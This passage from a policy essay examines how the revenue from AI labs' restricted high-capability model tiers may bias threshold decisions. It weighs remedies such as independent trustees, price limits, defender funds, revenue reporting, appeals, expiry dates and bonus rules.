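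| Deciding | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer found the threshold not crossed | The trustees decide, using a standard of proof set in advance |
| Publishing | The public report put the speed-up below 2 and left out how close it was | The trustees publish the verdict with the range of estimates |
| Outside check | METR's review appeared 83 days after the report | The outside teams finish before the decision |

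Trustees might have reached the same verdict as Anthropic, since most of the researchers who had seen the private evidence leaned toward Anthropic's view. In a case this close, the standard of proof matters more than who applies it. If the outside teams had put the chance of a crossing at 40%, trustees who required a chance above 50% would have agreed with Anthropic, while trustees who acted on any chance above 25% would have declared the threshold crossed.

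The right standard of evidence for declaring a threshold crossed depends on how burdensome the declaration is. For this threshold, it mainly meant more security work, record-keeping and reporting, and it didn't stop any sales. If missing a real crossing would be 20 times as bad as taking on those duties, it makes sense to declare at any chance above 5%. By that standard, the trustees would have declared the threshold met in August, almost three months before Anthropic did. They would also have published the 40% estimate, so that readers didn't mistake the precaution for a finding that the threshold had been crossed.

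Delay would cost far more if it held up a product launch. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. If a new model added 5% to the revenue of a company the size of Anthropic, delaying it that long would cost about $700 million in sales, and a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime. No lab would accept that for every launch. Evaluators already inside the company could avoid much of the wait by starting during training, leaving only the last tests to check when the model was ready.

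## Could the earnings of restricted tiers be limited or kept apart from the decision?

A lab or a lawmaker could leave threshold decisions with the lab's executives but reduce what the lab earns from a restriction. This would avoid the delays and shortage of assessors that come with outside decision-makers. It would do little about gains that don't appear in a tier's sales, such as protection against copying. It could also backfire, because a lab that earns less from restricting a model has less reason to restrict it.

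### Limiting the price

The simplest rule would stop a lab from charging vetted customers more than the public. Anthropic already prices Mythos 5.2 this way. For faster answers, vetted customers pay the same higher rate that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists for the public.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber costs $100 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for its public model, Astra. Suppose vetted customers buy a trillion output tokens a year, and each million costs the lab $20 to produce. The lab would make a yearly profit of $80 million at the restricted price, $30 million at the public price, and nothing if it sold at cost. Charging the public price would remove most of the profit in this example, but the lab would still profit from work that its public model would refuse.

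A lab can get around equal pricing by selling a restricted model that has no public equivalent. OpenAI prices each Daybreak tier the same as its underlying model, but the public can't buy the model under Red, so the policy lets OpenAI charge Red customers any price. An effective limit would have to name a public model for comparison and allow for differences in running costs. Discounts can also leave the premium in place, since OpenAI's half-price offer to governments excludes Red.

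Selling at cost is even more open to dispute, because someone has to decide what counts as a cost. In the example, running the model costs $20 million. If the lab also counts $30 million of its training costs, the "cost" price rises from $20 to $50, which is the public price.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) uses an economic model to study how AI providers could favour their own products over those of customers who compete with them. Besanson describes cost-plus pricing, in which a regulator lets providers charge their costs plus a fixed margin, as simple and verifiable, but advises against it because it would reduce innovation. The costs seem harder to verify than Besanson suggests when one training run produces both the public and the restricted version.

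### Giving the surplus to defenders

A lab could instead charge what customers will pay and give the surplus to a fund for defenders, run by people the lab doesn't appoint. If a tier brought in $400 million a year and cost $160 million to run, the fund would receive $240 million.

Neither lab has gone that far. The nearest thing is the Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It gives organisations that help secure open-source software $35 million in Claude credits rather than cash. If Claude costs 40% of its list price to run, the credits cost Anthropic $14 million.

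OpenAI likewise decides who benefits from its $1 billion commitment to defenders. Submitting its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form doesn't guarantee funding or access to a model. Both programmes can help defenders who couldn't otherwise pay, but neither requires the lab running it to give up its profit from restricted tiers.

Even an independent fund could send money back to the lab. If it spent half of its $240 million on the lab's models, and the lab made a 60% margin on those sales, the lab would recover $72 million in profit. The fund would need to be free to buy from competitors or hire engineers, and an auditor would have to check the costs the lab deducted before paying into the fund.

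The fund would also create new supporters for the restriction, because a charity that paid its staff with the money would have a reason to argue that the danger persisted. Trustees could reduce that incentive by keeping a few years' income in reserve, so that grants could continue after the tier ended.

### Reporting the revenue separately

Reporting each tier's earnings separately would show how large the lab's financial stake is, though it wouldn't reduce it. A lab could publish each tier's paid sales, the credits it gave away and the contracts it had signed for future years, much as US companies disclose the audit and non-audit fees they pay their auditors. Contracts for future years matter because expected sales may influence a decision more than current sales do, as seems to have happened with auditors.

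It is hard to decide which revenue belongs to a restricted tier. Anthropic bills scans by its Claude Security product as ordinary token usage, even though they run on Mythos. On its two most expensive individual plans, Mythos and Fable share an allowance of up to half the weekly usage limit. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses Mythos for a tenth of their work, the lab could attribute $20 to the restricted tier. It could also attribute nothing if the customer would have subscribed anyway, or all $200 if the customer subscribed to get Mythos.

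The lab could settle most of this by reporting how many tokens it served with loosened safeguards, valued at list price. Its systems already have to identify which safeguards apply to each request, so the count should be easy to produce and hard to dispute.

### Who gets in, and who can appeal

Fair admission rules reduce a lab's financial stake in a restricted tier when places are scarce. Suppose 1,000 organisations qualify for a tier with room for 100. The 100 largest would each spend $2 million a year and the others $50,000. The lab would earn $200 million a year by admitting the largest, but an average of $24.5 million by drawing lots. If there is room for everyone, fair rules don't reduce the tier's income, though they still stop the lab from granting access as a favour.

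Both labs publish some of their criteria. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers building attacks and testing defences with permission. Only organisations can apply. The target is two weeks, but high demand is causing delays.
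- Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids. There is no target, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

The rules make some allowance for small businesses. A testing firm with no recognised accreditation can still get Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and supplies recent evidence of its work.

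OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak. But it also considers an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a large customer will usually look better on that measure than a small one. Labs can also make money from their access requirements. Both labs require individuals to have a paid plan, so a lab that couldn't charge more for the restricted model could raise the price of the plan instead.

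Neither lab's published rules provide for an independent appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI used to rule out retries and appeals for verification. It now sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. After a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individual Blue users' access, apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

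Labs have good reason to keep some checks secret, because publishing them all would help impostors pass. An outside arbiter could examine the checks in confidence and decide appeals.

Toh and Jain (2026) go further in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposing that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the tiers and the conditions for access. This would stop labs from favouring their best customers, but governments also favour some users over others. Techzine reported in June 2026 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to Project Glasswing but then learned that it could no longer have access, apparently because of US export restrictions.

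### What competition law can do

Competition law might stop a lab from using a safety restriction against its business rivals. Anthropic, for example, could use its restriction on Mythos this way, because a company that wants to sell a Mythos-based competitor to Claude Security needs Anthropic's approval.

Labs have cut off competitors before. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, a coding start-up, when OpenAI was about to buy the company in 2025. An Anthropic executive said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Outsiders would have found the decision harder to challenge if Anthropic had given a safety reason instead.

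An excluded company has little recourse under US law, because even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor. Brookings supports a new rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but doubts that Congress will pass one. It also points out that a company cut off by one lab can usually turn to another. Switching is harder with restricted tiers, because few labs offer a comparable model and each does its own vetting.

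Zapata Sevilla, in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, finds the legal standard for refusing access uncertain and argues that the law should require access only when a strict test is met. A strict test makes particular sense for dangerous models, because a court order to open a restricted tier could give the model to people who would misuse it. A ban on discriminating between customers carries less risk if it protects only those who have passed the same safety checks.

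Besanson proposes that regulators identify restrictions that deserve attention by multiplying the gap in ability between the restricted and public models by the share of paying customers the lab excludes. For Glasswing in April 2026, Besanson put the gap at 0.25 to 0.40 and the excluded share at 0.95, for a score of 0.24 to 0.38. A score above 0.2 without adequate transparency is one of four conditions for regulating a provider. A regulated lab would have to publish its reasons for a restriction, let auditors check whether it had excluded anyone with a comparable need, and set out the technical conditions for wider release. A restriction that met these duties would normally count as a genuine safety measure, and Besanson judged that Glasswing did.

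The share of customers a lab excludes is a poor measure of unfairness, because most customers have no need for a model that builds attacks. If a lab with 300,000 business customers admitted all 5,000 qualified security teams among them, it would still exclude about 98%. A regulator would learn more from the share of qualified applicants the lab turned away.

### Restrictions that expire

An expiry date would make it harder for a lab to keep a restriction in place after the reason for it has weakened. Besanson argues that a lab can earn extra income from a restricted model for as long as it chooses not to release it, because competition between ordinary models doesn't erode that income. This overstates the lab's power, because a rival can put a similar model on general sale, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 within weeks of Mythos Preview's launch.

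Each restriction could expire after six months, roughly the time open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, unless the lab justified it again to an outside reviewer. A lab that expected to keep a tier earning $400 million a year for three years would have $1.2 billion in sales at stake. With a six-month term, it could count on only $200 million, and the rest would depend on the evidence for renewing the restriction.

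A lab could avoid a deadline set for each model by releasing new ones. Anthropic has had four restricted Mythos models since April and replaced each of the first three within six months. The deadline would therefore have to apply to the ability, such as writing working attacks on browsers, and not restart when a new model arrived.

If a lab missed a deadline, a safer default would be to keep the restriction and send the tier's profits to the defenders' fund until the reviewer accepted the lab's case. Opening a dangerous model to everyone at that point would be reckless. The reviewer also shouldn't require proof that an alternative is equally safe before anyone can loosen a restriction, which is the standard Jazz wanted for Xyrem.

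### Taking sales out of bonuses

A lab could stop counting restricted-tier sales towards the bonuses of people who make threshold decisions, much as Britain's largest audit firms can't reward auditors for sending business to the firm's consultants.

Excluding only the restricted tier's revenue from bonuses could make the bias worse, though. Suppose an executive's bonus is 0.1% of revenue, and restricting a model would lose $700 million in general sales but bring in $400 million from vetted customers. If the bonus includes all revenue, restricting the model costs the executive $300,000. If it excludes the restricted tier, the executive loses $700,000 and has a stronger reason to find the model safe. The bonus should exclude sales of every model the executive has to judge.

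Shares would still link the executive's wealth to the tier. If a tier provides 0.6% of a lab's revenue and the share price reflects that in proportion, $600,000 of an executive's $100 million in shares depends on the tier, more than the $400,000 it would have added to the bonus. The lab could also reward the same sales under another name, for instance through a target for the number of organisations protected. Changing the bonus would cost little and is worth doing, but the experiments on pay suggest that it would remove only a little bias.

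### If the profit goes, does the caution go too?

Taking the profit out of restricted tiers would help if labs restrict models too readily, but it would make them less careful if they restrict too rarely. Removing the profit would also remove a reason for labs to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a later threshold, in cases where that declaration would close the tier.

The earlier illustration can show both effects. Selling a dangerous model openly costs the lab 100. Restricting the model loses 20 in public sales, and the restricted tier would earn 10 a year for four years. The table gives the probability of danger above which the lab restricts the model.

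| Who keeps the tier's profit | Lab restricts the new model above | A year later, lab declares a threshold that ends the tier above |
|---|---|---|
| Lab keeps everything | Any probability | 0.30 |
| Lab keeps nothing | 0.20 | Any probability |
| Lab keeps all of it in the first year, half in the second, then nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A lab that keeps all the earnings from a restricted tier restricts even harmless models, and is then reluctant to lift the restriction. A lab that keeps none of them has no tier to protect, but it openly sells a model that has a 15% chance of being dangerous, when the impartial assessor in the earlier example would restrict anything above 5%. The tapering rule rewards caution at the start and leaves the lab little income to protect later. The numbers here happen to work out neatly, and nobody could set the taper so exactly in practice. Like expiry dates, the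 taper would have to be tied to the ability rather than the model, or each new release would restart it.

Several remedies make sense whether labs restrict too readily or too rarely. Reporting a restricted tier's earnings separately doesn't change the incentive to restrict, and fair rules for admitting customers, with a right of appeal, mainly limit favouritism. Bonuses that don't depend on any model sales remove a financial reason to restrict a model or to release it widely. Expiry dates also work in either case, provided the restriction stays in force while the lab argues for renewing it.

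It is harder to judge whether labs should charge the same for restricted models as for public ones. Anthropic has kept Mythos restricted without charging a premium, so a lab doesn't always need to charge more to be cautious. But a lab that trains a special model for a few hundred security teams may need a higher price to cover its costs. If it couldn't charge that price, it might put the same abilities into a public model instead.

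Selling restricted tiers at cost, or giving up the whole surplus from the first day, makes sense only if labs restrict too readily. The threshold decisions of 2025 and 2026 offer little evidence that they do, and in the closest calls Anthropic leaned towards judging the risk to be lower. Without stronger evidence, a lawmaker who wanted to limit profits from these tiers would do better to let labs keep them at first and reduce them over time.
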